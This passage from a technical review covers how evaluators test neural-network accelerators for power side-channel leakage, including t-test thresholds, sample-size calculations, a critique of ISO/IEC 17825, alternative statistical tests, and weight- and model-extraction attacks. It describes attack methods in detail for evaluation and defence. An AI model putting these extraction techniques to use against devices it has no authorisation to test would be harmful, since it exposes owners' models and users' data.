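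Metal shielding is expected to stop attacks from a distance, even without masking or shuffling. It would help less against someone who can open the device and hold a probe to the chip. Evaluators have to measure the finished product in its case to test shielding, but a bare development board is better for testing masking.

### Sensors inside the chip

On an FPGA, an attacker may be able to measure the supply voltage without any laboratory equipment. When a circuit draws more current, the voltage near it drops slightly, which slows nearby logic. A time-to-digital converter is a small circuit that measures this delay. According to *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs* (2020), such attacks use the converter because it can follow changes lasting about one clock cycle, while a ring oscillator, a simpler sensor, needs a long measuring period to be precise.

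The attacker must place a sensor circuit on the same chip as the neural network. This would be possible if a cloud company let several customers share an FPGA. Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, used such a sensor to reconstruct colour photographs from a network's first layer. They isolated that layer and measured it under favourable conditions, and a trained model supplied some of the colour and detail in the reconstructed images. They note that commercial clouds still assign each FPGA to one customer at a time.

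An on-chip sensor is even more sensitive to position than a probe. The survey *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021) describes one such attack that worked only when the sensor was in the row of logic blocks directly beside the accelerator, and other active circuits nearby could spoil the measurement. An evaluator testing a shared FPGA should therefore try several sensor positions, including the closest one the platform would let another customer use.

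## Statistical tests for leakage

After recording the traces, the evaluator must decide whether they depend on anything secret. One way is to attack the device, but a failed attack doesn't show that a better one would also fail, and researchers keep inventing new attacks. *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825* (Whitnall and Oswald, 2019) examines the main alternative, leakage detection. The evaluator looks for any dependence of the traces on the data without trying to extract the secret, and therefore needs no leakage model or list of candidate weights.

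Leakage detection is a hypothesis test. The evaluator records two groups of traces under different conditions and takes as the null hypothesis that both follow the same distribution. The evaluator then calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if the null hypothesis were true. If that probability is extremely low, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis and reports a leak. Otherwise, the evaluator has only failed to find one. A false positive is a reported leak that does not exist, and a false negative is a real leak that the test misses.

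### The t-test and its threshold

The most common method is Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), which the company Cryptography Research presented in 2011. At each point of the trace, the evaluator calculates Welch's t statistic:

t = (x̄ − ȳ) / √(s_x²/n_x + s_y²/n_y)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the average readings of the two groups, s_x² and s_y² are the variances of the readings, and n_x and n_y are the numbers of traces. Suppose a leak shifts the average by 3% of the noise's standard deviation. Then t will be around 2.1 with 10,000 traces in each group and around 4.7 with 50,000.

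TVLA counts any t value above 4.5 or below −4.5 as a leak. At a single point where nothing leaks, t crosses this threshold about seven times in a million, a rate that researchers usually round to 0.00001. According to *Rosita++* (2021), which describes a tool for removing leakage from cryptographic code, this figure assumes that the groups are similar in size and spread and contain more than 1,000 traces in total.

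A fixed-versus-random test compares a group of measurements that all use the same input with a group that uses random inputs. In a fixed-versus-fixed test, each group has its own constant input. Either test can miss a leak if the evaluator chooses unlucky values. Suppose a device leaks the Hamming weight of a byte, which is the number of 1s in it. A random byte contains four 1s on average. Whitnall and Oswald give the example of the fixed value 15 (00001111), which also contains four, so a fixed-versus-random test would show no difference in the averages. A fixed-versus-fixed test would show the largest possible difference, eight 1s, between 0 and 255, but none between 15 and 240, because both contain four.

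Evaluators of ciphers usually assume that a fixed input will produce a large difference somewhere, because a cipher computes many values from each input. This assumption is less likely to hold if the evaluator changes only one input of one neuron, because far fewer values depend on that input. Repeating the test with other fixed inputs helps, and *Rosita* (2019), the predecessor of *Rosita++*, recommends it.

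Both designs are non-specific, meaning the evaluator doesn't have to decide in advance which value might leak. TVLA also includes specific tests, in which the evaluator groups the random-input traces by one value inside the computation, such as a single bit, and compares the groups. To look for second-order leakage, evaluators usually subtract the average at each point, square the difference and run the same t-test on the squares.

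### Varying the input to test a weight

In a typical test of a cipher, the evaluator keeps the key fixed and varies the plaintext. In the original TVLA procedure, the evaluator chooses the fixed plaintext to produce particular values in a middle round, after the cipher has mixed the plaintext with the key several times.

Mikulec and colleagues applied this design to a neural network. To test the first weight of a neuron, they kept it fixed and varied the input that the device multiplies by it. But a network does not mix inputs and weights as thoroughly as a cipher mixes plaintext and key. With a weight of 0.8 and inputs of 0.5 and 1, the device first loads the input and then computes the product, 0.4 or 0.8. A t-test may detect a difference at both steps, but the first difference depends only on the input, which the attacker chose and already knows. A device could therefore fail the test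 even if it never used the weight.

A detected difference shows that the traces depend on the input. If the user's data is the secret, this is direct evidence of a problem. If the secret is a weight, the evaluator still has to show that the difference comes from a value that depends on that weight, for example by attacking the points where the difference appears.

As in a timing test, the evaluator could instead compare two sets of weights on the same inputs, if the device accepts new weights. A difference between the traces would reflect the weights themselves, but it might not help every attacker. If the device leaks a weight only while reading it from memory, the leak is the same in every trace from the target. A profiled attacker could compare those traces with traces from a practice device, but an unprofiled attacker would have nothing to compare them with.

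### How many traces make a pass meaningful

A test that finds no leak is informative only if it would probably have found one. Statisticians call the probability of detecting a real effect the test's power. It depends on the number of traces, the threshold and the standardised effect size d, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the readings. For two groups of equal size, Whitnall and Oswald give the total number of traces needed as

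N = 4(z_α/2 + z_β)² / d²

where α is the false-positive rate, β is the false-negative rate, and the z values come from the normal distribution. For α = 0.00001, z_α/2 is 4.42. For a power of 80%, β is 0.2 and z_β is 0.84. Detecting an effect of 0.01 then takes

4 × (4.42 + 0.84)² / 0.01² ≈ 1.1 million traces

or about 550,000 in each group. Halving the effect quadruples the number. The table uses the same α and power.

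| Standardised effect | What it corresponds to | Traces needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | "Small" in the usual statistical classification | 2,800 |
| 0.04 | About the smallest effect Whitnall and Oswald exploited on three devices | 69,000 |
| 0.01 | "Very small" | 1.1 million |
| 0.001 | "Tiny", a category Whitnall and Oswald propose for leaks in well-protected hardware | 111 million |

To find out which effects matter in practice, Whitnall and Oswald attacked AES on an ARM Cortex-M0, an 8051 microcontroller and an RFID chip. They counted an effect as real only if an attack at that point found the correct part of the key both with all the traces and with 99% of them. The smallest such effects were 0.044, 0.041 and 0.062, respectively. For the category of smaller effects, they cite attacks on masked hardware that used up to 500 million traces.

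The evaluator has to choose the effect size before the test, based on earlier experiments or a judgement about which leaks would be harmful. Estimating it from the test's own data is circular, because the resulting power adds no information beyond the test result.

Whitnall and Oswald expect exploiting a leak to take fewer traces than detecting it, since an attacker looks for one particular weakness with a method suited to it. Their attacks used 10,000 traces or fewer from each device, while a t-test at the 4.5 threshold would need about 69,000 to detect the weakest of the exploited effects reliably. A device that passes the t-test with 50,000 traces could therefore be vulnerable to an attack with 10,000.

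### False alarms in long traces

The false-positive rate of 0.00001 applies to one point, but evaluators test every point in the trace. A t-test with a threshold of 4.5 would give about 31 false alarms on average for a device that leaks nothing, if its traces were as long as those in CSI NN (about 4.6 million points).

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable overall false-positive rate by the number of tests. For an overall rate of 1% and 100,000 points, the rate per point is one in ten million, and the threshold rises from 4.5 to about 5.3. The test then needs roughly 40% more traces to keep the same power.

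To guard against false alarms, TVLA originally required the evaluator to record two sets of traces, and the device failed only if the same point crosses the threshold in both sets, in the same direction. Whitnall and Oswald calculate that this makes false alarms very rare even in traces of several million points. They prefer the Bonferroni correction because it generally detects more leaks with the same total number of traces, whereas repeating the test leaves only half the traces for each run.

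Evaluators also risk more false alarms when they recalculate t during the recording and stop as soon as it crosses the threshold. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *The Price of Peeking*, measured the effect on electromagnetic traces of ML-KEM, a cryptographic scheme, running on a Cortex-M4. They assigned the traces to two groups at random, so every alarm was false. A single test after 4,096 traces gave a false alarm in 0.0% to 4.7% of trials, depending on the recording. Testing after every 1,000 traces as well raised this to between 2.7% and 12.9%.

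Their traces had 13,000 or 20,000 points. If the points had been independent, a single test would have given a false alarm in about 8% or 13% of trials, respectively. The measured rates were lower, probably because neighbouring points are correlated. Evaluators can run the same check on their own recordings, without collecting new traces, to learn how often their method gives false alarms on their equipment.

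Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also adapted a test that stays valid however often the evaluator checks the results. The evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on which trace in each new pair belongs to which group, using a model trained on earlier traces. If the traces contain no information about the groups, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. On recordings with added noise, the main version of this test needed 1.7 to 2.4 times as many traces as a comparable test with the number of traces fixed in advance. On the original recordings, where the leaks were strong, it typically stopped after 2% to 8% of the 4,096 traces. The test is most useful when the evaluator doesn't know in advance how strong the leak is.

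### The critique of ISO/IEC 17825

ISO/IEC 17825 is an international standard for testing cryptographic devices against side-channel attacks. Its first edition, from 2016, used TVLA as the only required test for differential attacks on symmetric ciphers such as AES. Whitnall and Oswald found that this edition's testing procedure produced too many false alarms and missed small leaks. The standard doesn't cover neural networks, but this criticism applies to anyone who borrows the first edition's numbers.

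The 2016 edition set the false-positive rate at 0.05 per point, about 5,000 times the rate implied by TVLA's threshold of 4.5, and did not correct for the number of points. It kept the rule that a leak must appear in two recordings, but at such a high rate the rule gives little protection against false positives. Whitnall and Oswald calculate that a device without leaks is more likely than not to fail once its traces have 600 points. They conclude that a laboratory following the standard exactly would fail practically every device.

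The sample sizes were also too small. The standard requires 10,000 traces for security level 3 and 100,000 for level 4. Whitnall and Oswald suspect that these numbers come from an older scheme based on attacks, which need fewer traces. They found the standard's wording ambiguous, and for their figures in the table they assumed a single test that uses all the traces.

| | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
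| Traces | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Maximum recording time per test | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Chance of detecting an effect of 0.01 | 7% | 35% |
| Smallest effect detected with 95% power | 0.072 | 0.023 |

Level 3 testing would therefore often miss a leak of the size that Whitnall and Oswald exploited on ordinary microcontrollers. These figures use the lenient false-positive rate of 0.05. At TVLA's stricter rate, and with false negatives equally rare, the smallest detectable effects more than double, to 0.174 and 0.055. Changing the threshold can't reduce both false positives and missed leaks, because a stricter threshold misses more leaks. Whitnall and Oswald recommend larger samples and a two-stage procedure that uses one recording to find likely leaks and a second to test only those.

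The second edition of *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (ISO/IEC, January 2024) has updated test methods, numbered requirements and a new introduction on how much security a pass implies. According to the introduction, a pass gives only a "low to medium" level of assurance, because the tester treats the device as a closed box. The introduction also warns that more sophisticated attacks can succeed on a device that has passed, and that the method takes no account of particular countermeasures such as random masking. The standard still concentrates on first-order attacks and doesn't require testers to try template attacks or CPA.

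The revision also seems to address the complaint about false alarms. Secure-IC, a security company whose co-founder Sylvain Guilley was the revision's lead editor, wrote before the release that testers would be able to adjust the false-positive rate. This solves the problem only if they set the rate low enough for the length of their traces. Secure-IC also sells testing tools built around the new edition, so it has an interest in presenting it favourably. Whitnall and Oswald's figures describe the 2016 rules, so they can't support a criticism of the current ones.

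### The Anderson–Darling test on a shuffled network

Welch's t-test compares averages, so it can miss a leak that changes only the spread or shape of the readings. Mikulec and colleagues therefore tried the Anderson–Darling test, which compares whole distributions. The evaluator pools the n readings from each group at one point in the trace and sorts all 2n of them. Let M_i be the number of first-group readings among the i smallest. If nothing leaks, about half of them should come from each group, so M_i should be close to i/2. The statistic adds up the deviations:

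A² = (1/n²) Σ (2nM_i − ni)² / (i(2n − i)), for i from 1 to 2n − 1

The denominator in A² is smallest at both ends of the sorted list, so differences among the lowest and highest readings get more weight. A t threshold of 4.5 has a nominal false-positive rate of about 0.0000068. To compare the two tests fairly, the team calculated the A² threshold that gives the same rate, which is 11.18.

The team tested a single neuron protected by a countermeasure that shuffled the order of its 784 multiplications for every inference. They varied only the first input and took the other 783 from a single image. They used two fixed-versus-random and two fixed-versus-fixed settings, with 25,000 traces in each group. From about 20,000 traces per group onward, A² stayed above its threshold across these settings, while t generally stayed close to its threshold. In one fixed-versus-random setting examined in detail,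 A² crossed its threshold at three points, while t did not cross its threshold at any.

The t-test had little chance of detecting the shuffled multiplications. The multiplication under test falls at a given point in the trace in only one of 784 inferences, or about 32 of the 25,000 traces in a group. This shrinks the difference between the group averages 784-fold. With 50,000 traces in total, a t-test reliably detects effects of about 0.05 or more. To remain detectable after shuffling, the original effect would have had to be about 37, but the largest that Whitnall and Oswald measured on their devices was 1.4.

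Shuffling doesn't hide the neuron's final sum, which includes the varied product whatever the order. This may explain one of the two points the team later attacked, the one in the last 100 clock cycles. The other point is harder to explain because it came about 40 cycles after the start, when the device was probably working on the first of the 784 multiplications, and shuffling rarely puts the varied input first. The paper doesn't identify the operation behind either point.

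Some of the three detections could be false alarms. The team tested 108,300 points, so a leak-free device would give 108,300 × 0.0000068, or about 0.7, false alarms on average. If the points were independent, the chance of at least one would be 52%, and the chance of three or more about 4%. Real points aren't independent, so false alarms tend to cluster, and three close together would be less surprising than 4% suggests. The t value hovered near 4.5 because, with this many independent points, the highest t value from a leak-free device would exceed 4.5 about half the time.

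The agreement between settings is better evidence of a leak than the three points. If none of the four settings leaked, all four would still produce at least one false alarm only about 7% of the time, again assuming independence. The statistic also grew as the team added traces, as expected from a real leak. The traces probably depend on the input, though any one of the three points could still be a false alarm. Testing a second recording at only those points would have almost eliminated this doubt.

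The experiment also doesn't show that evaluators need the new test to find this leak. Mikulec and colleagues compared it only with the ordinary t-test on averages. The second-order t-test, the established way to detect a change in spread, might have crossed its threshold at the same points.

To check whether the leak was useful, the team ran a correlation attack on the first weight with 50,000 traces. They multiplied the readings at two prominent peaks of A² and correlated the result with predictions for 10,000 candidate weights between −0.5 and 0.5. The attack ranked the correct exponent byte first. This byte gives a floating-point number's approximate size, and here it placed the weight's absolute value between 0.0625 and 0.125. The same attack at the two highest peaks of t did worse.

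The result supports the claim that the leak depends on the weight as well as the input, because the attack's predictions depend on both. But the candidate weights have only 14 different exponents, so a random guess would be right one time in 14. The team averaged the rank over ten random orderings of the traces, but once the attack uses all 50,000 traces, every ordering contains the same data and gives the same answer. They also multiplied the readings without first subtracting their averages, so a leak at only one point could have produced the result, and the attack doesn't prove that both points leak. The comparison with the t-test is rather unfair, since t had not crossed its threshold at either of its two peaks and an evaluator would have had no reason to attack there.

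### Chi-squared tests and trained classifiers

The chi-squared test also compares whole distributions, but the evaluator first sorts the readings into bins and counts them. Moradi and colleagues proposed it for leakage detection in 2018. Suppose that each group has 1,000 readings:

| Group | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 800 | 100 |
| Second | 150 | 700 | 150 |

If the bins are symmetrical, the two groups can have the same average, and a t-test would then detect no leak. The chi-squared statistic, the sum of (observed − expected)²/expected over the six cells, is 26.7. This exceeds 23.8, the threshold for three bins at the usual false-positive rate, so the test detects a leak. With only two bins, divided at the centre, each group could have had 500 readings in each bin, and the statistic would have been zero.

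Mikulec and colleagues ran this test on their four settings with five bin counts between 5 and 50 and two ways of setting the bin boundaries. The bin count that most often gave the strongest result was 10 in some cases and 20, 30 or 50 in others. Trying several bin counts and reporting the strongest result raises the false-positive rate. The Anderson–Darling test has the practical advantage of not requiring a bin count. However, the paper doesn't report whether the chi-squared test detected more or fewer leaks, so it doesn't show which test is more sensitive.

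Deep-learning leakage assessment, which Moos and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a neural network instead of a formula. The evaluator trains the network to tell which of two groups a trace belongs to, then tests it on new traces. If nothing leaks, the network should do no better than guessing. For 10,000 test traces, half from each group, guessing would give about 5,000 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 50. About 5,215 correct answers would be enough to report a leak at a false-positive rate of 0.00001. The network can combine many points and cope with misaligned traces, so the method is well suited to evaluating countermeasures that spread a leak over time.

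Because the network takes the whole trace as input, the evaluator runs one test instead of 108,300. But evaluators often train several networks and look for the best, which reintroduces the multiple-testing problem. To correct for this, *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction* (2024) applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction to the ten best models. At an overall rate of 0.01, the smallest of the ten p-values must be at most 0.001, the next at most 0.01/9, and so on. The method also requires separate training traces, and a network may fail to find leakage because it was poorly trained.

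Moos and colleagues tried the method on FPGA, custom-chip and microcontroller implementations of the PRESENT cipher, and reported that it outperformed both the t-test and the chi-squared test in every scenario they considered. The simpler t-test is enough on some devices. *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2* (2026) applied a t-test and a trained classifier to the same traces of a protected AES implementation on a Raspberry Pi microcontroller, with 1.5 million traces in each group. The t-test immediately showed first-order leakage, and the classifier also detected leakage. A 2026 comparison by Chowdhury and Oswald, which Feretzakis and Papaspyridis cite, was less favourable to classifiers. The most robust approaches in its scenarios were classical single-point testing with a correction for multiple tests, and distance covariance, a measure of statistical dependence that can cover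 several points at once.

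## Measuring how far an attack succeeds

A leakage test can show that traces depend on the data, but not how much of the secret an attacker could recover. To measure that, evaluators repeatedly attack a device whose secret they know and record how close each attack comes to recovering it. The same results can make a countermeasure look strong or weak, depending on how the evaluator summarises them.

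### One weight, several figures

In most attacks on weights, the attacker scores every candidate value and ranks the candidates from most to least likely. The evaluator then looks up the rank of the true value. Socha and colleagues define the success rate as the probability that the true value ranks first with a given number of traces, and guessing entropy as its expected rank with that number. They also define an n-th order success rate, the probability that the true value is among the first n, which suits an attacker who can try out several candidates. The number of traces to recovery is the smallest number with which the attack meets a chosen standard, such as a success rate of 90%.

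Suppose an evaluator attacks the same weight five times, with fresh traces each time. This table uses invented data to show how the true value ranks among the candidates as the number of traces grows.

| | 500 traces | 1,000 traces | 2,000 traces | 4,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack C | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack D | 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
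| Attack E | 64 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| Success rate | 0% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Average position | 18.8 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1 |

The evaluator could truthfully report that recovery takes 1,000 traces (the attack succeeds more than half the time), 2,000 (it succeeds four times out of five) or 4,000 (it always succeeds). A trace count is therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding success rate.

The two measures can also rank attacks differently. Suppose a rival method put the true value second in all five runs with 1,000 traces. Its success rate would be 0%, against 60% in the table, but its average position would be 2, against 4.2. Attack E accounts for most of the 4.2. An attacker who can test two candidates would prefer the rival method because it would then succeed in all five runs.

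Socha and colleagues warn that neither measure is trustworthy without a large number of independent experiments. Five is not many, since an attack that works only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five about once in 20. Drawing many random selections from one pool of traces, as in *Guess My Weight*, does not make the experiments independent. Casalino and colleagues used five separate sets of traces, which is better, but the weights were the same in all five.

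Papers also use different scales:

| Position of the true value | Mikulec and colleagues, average rank | *BlackJack*, partial guessing entropy | Casalino and colleagues, guessing entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 16th | 16 | 15 | 4 |

A result of 1 is perfect on the first scale, but on the other two it means the true value typically came second. The scale in bits uses the base-2 logarithm of the position, and the two ways to average it give different results. For the invented attack with 1,000 traces, the average of the five logarithms is 1.0 bit, while the logarithm of the average position is 2.1 bits. The one weight that Casalino and colleagues did not reliably recover ended at 0.2 bits. If they averaged the logarithms, that would fit a true value that came first in four experiments and second in the fifth.

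The meaning of an average position also depends on the number of candidates. Random guessing would give an average position of 7.5 among the 14 exponents that Mikulec and colleagues considered, and about 20,000 among the 40,001 candidates in the first stage of *Guess My Weight*. An average position of 7 would therefore be barely better than guessing in the first study but close to success in the second.

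### How much of the weight

A cipher key has to be exactly right, but researchers have counted a neural network weight as recovered at very different levels of precision. Mikulec and colleagues found only the exponent byte of a 32-bit weight, which left the sign and the 23 fraction bits unknown and about 16.8 million values possible. An attacker who guessed the sign correctly and took the middle of the remaining range could still be off by up to half the weight's true size. In the *CSI NN* example, the recovered value was 0.890625 and the true weight was 0.89, an error of 0.07%. Fillo and colleagues counted a weight as recovered only if all 32 bits matched.

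An attacker's choice of candidate values also limits the precision of the result. Mikulec and colleagues spaced theirs 0.0001 apart. Few 32-bit weights fall exactly on that grid, so even a perfect ranking would usually have yielded a rounded value.

Horváth and colleagues list how many bits of each weight earlier attacks recovered, but interpreting those numbers requires knowing the weight's format. Gongye and colleagues recovered all eight bits of 8-bit integer weights, while Joud and colleagues recovered eight bits of 32-bit floating-point weights. A binarized network stores each weight as +1 or −1, so one bit is the whole weight. Horváth and colleagues report that the best attack on such networks recovered every weight correctly, and that others reached 99.99%.

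Recovering one weight is also much easier than recovering a whole network. Apart from attacks on binarized networks, most of the work that Horváth and colleagues surveyed extracts only first-layer weights, often the nine weights of a single 3×3 kernel. If an attack recovers each weight correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all nine right 91% of the time. In a network with 6,000 weights, like the one in *CSI NN*, it would get about 60 wrong.

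The number of traces doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of weights, because an attacker can reuse a recording. Casalino and colleagues used each set of 50,000 traces to attack 35 weights. The recording has to cover all the relevant operations, though, and the amount of analysis does grow in proportion. With 40,001 candidates for each weight, a network with a million weights would require about 40 billion candidate scores.

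### How exact a copy has to be

When Horváth and colleagues simulated inexact copies by adding random errors to the weights, they also compared three ResNet image classifiers with 18, 50 and 152 layers. All three were trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. As the correlation between the original and altered weights fell from 1 towards 0.90, accuracy fell too, more sharply in the deeper networks.

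The paper explains this as an accumulation of errors. In its example, a value in the second layer depends on 27 kernels in the first. If each kernel contributes an independent error with variance σ², the total error has variance 27σ², and its standard deviation is about five times that of a single error. But the useful signal also grows when a layer adds up 27 values, so this calculation alone doesn't show that errors overwhelm the signal. The simulated ResNets are better evidence of that.

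Recovered weights can contain sizeable errors even when their correlation with the true weights is close to 1. The correlation of 0.9994 that MobileNet needed to keep its accuracy above 77.8% corresponds to errors with a standard deviation of about 3.5% of the spread of the weights. Flipping the sign of three weights in 10,000 would lower the correlation by the same amount. The simulation covered only small errors spread over all the weights. A real attack may instead get most weights nearly right and a few badly wrong, and the curves don't show how well a network would tolerate that.

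Horváth and colleagues put the best extraction accuracy so far at 99.75%. That is too low for MobileNet, which would need 99.95% to stay above 80% accuracy. But DenseNet-121 needs only 99.7%, so by the same reasoning an attacker could already copy it if the attack were equally precise in every layer, which none of the surveyed attacks had shown on a large network.

Comparing weights one by one can also make a good copy look bad. As in the *Leaky Nets* example, a ReLU neuron's weights can all be four times too large without changing the network's output if the next layer compensates. An evaluator therefore has to bring both networks to a common scale before comparing weights, or compare their behaviour instead.

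### Task accuracy and agreement

*A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Sentieys and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals for someone who copies a model. Task accuracy is the share of inputs for which the copy gives the correct answer. Fidelity is how often the copy gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. The strictest form of fidelity is functional equivalence, identical outputs for every input. A looser version allows the outputs to differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs.

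Suppose the original model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly. One copy also gets 90 right, but its ten mistakes are on different images, so it agrees with the original on only 80. Another copy gets 88 right and agrees with the original on 96. A competitor who wants a working product would choose the first copy, while an attacker looking for inputs that fool the original would probably choose the second.

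Both measures need a baseline. If two networks each classify 98% of handwritten digits correctly, they must agree on at least 96% of them, even if different companies trained them separately. High agreement on an easy task is therefore weak evidence of theft. Agreement also depends on the test inputs. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports over 98% agreement between its copies and the originals on 100,000 random inputs. The originals classify images of digits or clothing, and agreement on such images could be higher or lower.

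Coqueret and colleagues used side-channel measurements to copy complete networks running on a microcontroller. Their attacker knew the architecture, could submit any input, saw only the predicted label and had no practice device. The attacker could tell from the traces when a neuron switched between active and inactive, even though the ReLU code ran in constant time. The copy of a fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters agreed with the original on 93.2% of inputs, and the copy of a shortened MobileNet agreed on 88.4%. Adversarial examples made with these copies fooled the originals 96.7% and 95.8% of the time. A copy can thus be almost as useful as the original for making adversarial examples, even if the two disagree on more than one input in ten.

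Low accuracy in a copied network is weak evidence that a defence works. In *BlackJack*, a network built from weights recovered under shuffling classified 11.7% of handwritten digits correctly, barely better than guessing, compared with 92.9% for the original. The researchers conclude that the recovered weights were of no use to an attacker. This is true for an attacker who runs the copy unchanged, but a network can fail completely when only some of its weights are wrong. Retraining the copy, or comparing its weights with the true ones, would show how much information the attack had obtained.

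### How many traces are enough

Evaluators also have to decide how many traces a countermeasure should withstand. For ciphers, Socha and colleagues cite real attacks from 2021 as a reason to protect against hundreds of millions of traces or more. Manufacturers can limit how many traces an attacker collects for one cipher key by changing the key regularly, but a network normally keeps the same weights. The accelerator that Dubey and colleagues built takes 122 milliseconds per inference, so an attacker who owned one could run a million inferences in about 34 hours.

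Dubey and colleagues argue that a neural network needs less protection than a cipher. They reason that a side-channel attack only needs to be made as hard as an attack that uses just the device's inputs and outputs. An input-output attack would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts against AES, but they estimate only a few million against a neural network, so a defence that withstands a few million traces would be enough.

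In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) copied a 100,000-parameter network that recognises handwritten digits. The attack took about three million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003. The attack works because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its output changes linearly with its input until a neuron switches on or off, which changes the slope, and the attacker can work out the weights from these changes.

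Comparing queries with traces is reasonable, because each requires the attacker to run one inference. The general principle is also sound, since there is little point in building a side-channel defence that is far harder to break than the easiest alternative attack. Dubey and colleagues use this principle to justify a masked circuit with less protection against glitches, which would need only about a third of the chip area. However, this smaller circuit doesn't meet their own standard, because a t-test on an adder built from it detected leakage after about 270,000 traces, well short of a few million.

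The comparison also assumes that the query-only attack would work on the device in question. Both networks read handwritten digits, but Carlini and colleagues' attack needs raw numerical outputs and ReLU neurons, while Dubey and colleagues' accelerator outputs only the most likely digit and uses a sign function instead of ReLU. Such a network's outputs change in steps, so they have no sloping lines whose bends could reveal the weights. Coqueret and colleagues point out that embedded devices often output only a label and use low-precision numbers, which makes the bends harder to measure. Manufacturers whose devices do output scores can round them or add noise, which makes query-only extraction harder but doesn't reduce leakage through the power supply.

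The 2020 query-only attack needed a manageable number of queries, but its computing time grew exponentially with the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) removed this exponential growth and applied its method to a network with about 1.2 million parameters. Coqueret and colleagues note, however, that the demonstration recovered only the neurons' signs and assumed that their weights had otherwise already been extracted, up to scale. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) extends this work to PReLU, a variant of ReLU, and gives attacks with polynomial complexity even when the attacker sees only the few highest scores.

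Attackers who see only labels, as they would on Dubey and colleagues' accelerator, have made slower progress. Their attacks still took exponential time in 2024, and a method described as polynomial-time followed in 2025. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes that description because some neurons are active for practically every input, and making them switch can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with depth. The paper also proposes a way to recover networks with such neurons. In September 2026, Ito and colleagues reported the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep ReLU networks. Each network had four or six hidden layers of only 16 neurons, and the attacker knew the architecture and could submit any numbers as inputs, not just valid pixel values.

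For each six-layer network, the attack collected 400,000 points at which a neuron's switching boundary meets the boundary between two labels. Locating each point precisely takes many queries because each query returns only a label, so the total was probably well over ten million queries. That is more than Dubey and colleagues' threshold, even though the networks were much narrower than theirs. If a device outputs only labels, a side-channel defence that fails after a few million traces could therefore be the device's weakest point.

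The threshold also doesn't account for attackers who combine the two kinds of attack, as Coqueret and colleagues did. Their method is query-only extraction, with traces replacing the missing numerical outputs. A small leak may be enough, because the attacker needs to learn only whether a neuron is active, not the value of a weight. Testing each attack separately could overestimate the effort a combined attack requires.

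The threshold may be too high, rather than too low, for an attacker who only wants good task accuracy. This attacker can train an imitation on the device's answers, which doesn't require exact weights and may take far fewer than a million queries. A single threshold for the number of traces therefore can't suit both this attacker and one who wants an exact copy.

None of this applies to the user's data, which Dubey and colleagues exclude from their threat model. An attacker can learn a device's weights by querying it, but can't recover an input that someone else ran on it earlier, such as a medical scan, in the same way. To test protection for private inputs, an evaluator has to measure how often an attack succeeds with a single trace from the victim, after as much profiling on another device as the threat model allows.

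## How masked neural networks have been tested

The mathematical proof that masking is secure assumes an idealised circuit, so evaluators still have to measure whether the real circuit behaves as assumed. Much of the published evidence on masked neural networks comes from one group at North Carolina State University, which has changed its test design several times since 2020.

### What a first-order claim promises

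Two-share designs are usually claimed to be first-order secure, meaning that the average reading at any single point of the trace does not depend on the secret. To mask a secret bit s, the device draws a random bit r and stores the shares r and s ⊕ r, where ⊕ (exclusive or, XOR) gives 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. Suppose the power draw at some moment reflects the total number of 1s in the two shares.

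| Secret bit | Possible pairs of shares | Number of 1s | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 or 11 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 01 or 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The traces for the two secrets have the same average but different variances. An ordinary t-test compares only averages, so it detects no difference however many traces the evaluator records, while a second-order test can tell the secrets apart. A correct claim of first-order security therefore doesn't rule out a successful second-order attack.

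More shares help only up to a point. *BlackJack* notes that an attack that analyses all the shares together can still recover the secret. Casalino and colleagues also describe the overhead as growing quadratically with the number of shares. Multiplying two masked bits takes four partial products with two shares per bit, and nine with three.

Security proofs for masking depend on assumptions about the hardware. Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues (2022), in *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks*, explain that a typical proof assumes the attacker can read only a limited number of intermediate values, one in the first-order case, and that each value leaks independently of the others. A proof also covers only what the designer chose to mask. For example, the North Carolina group's masked accelerators protect weights and biases, but their threat model excludes the architecture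 and the user's data.

### Switching off the random numbers

In *MaskedNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020) built an FPGA accelerator that recognizes handwritten digits using a neural network whose weights are all +1 or −1. The accelerator splits each pixel a into two shares, a random number r and the difference a − r, and sends them through the same adders one after the other.

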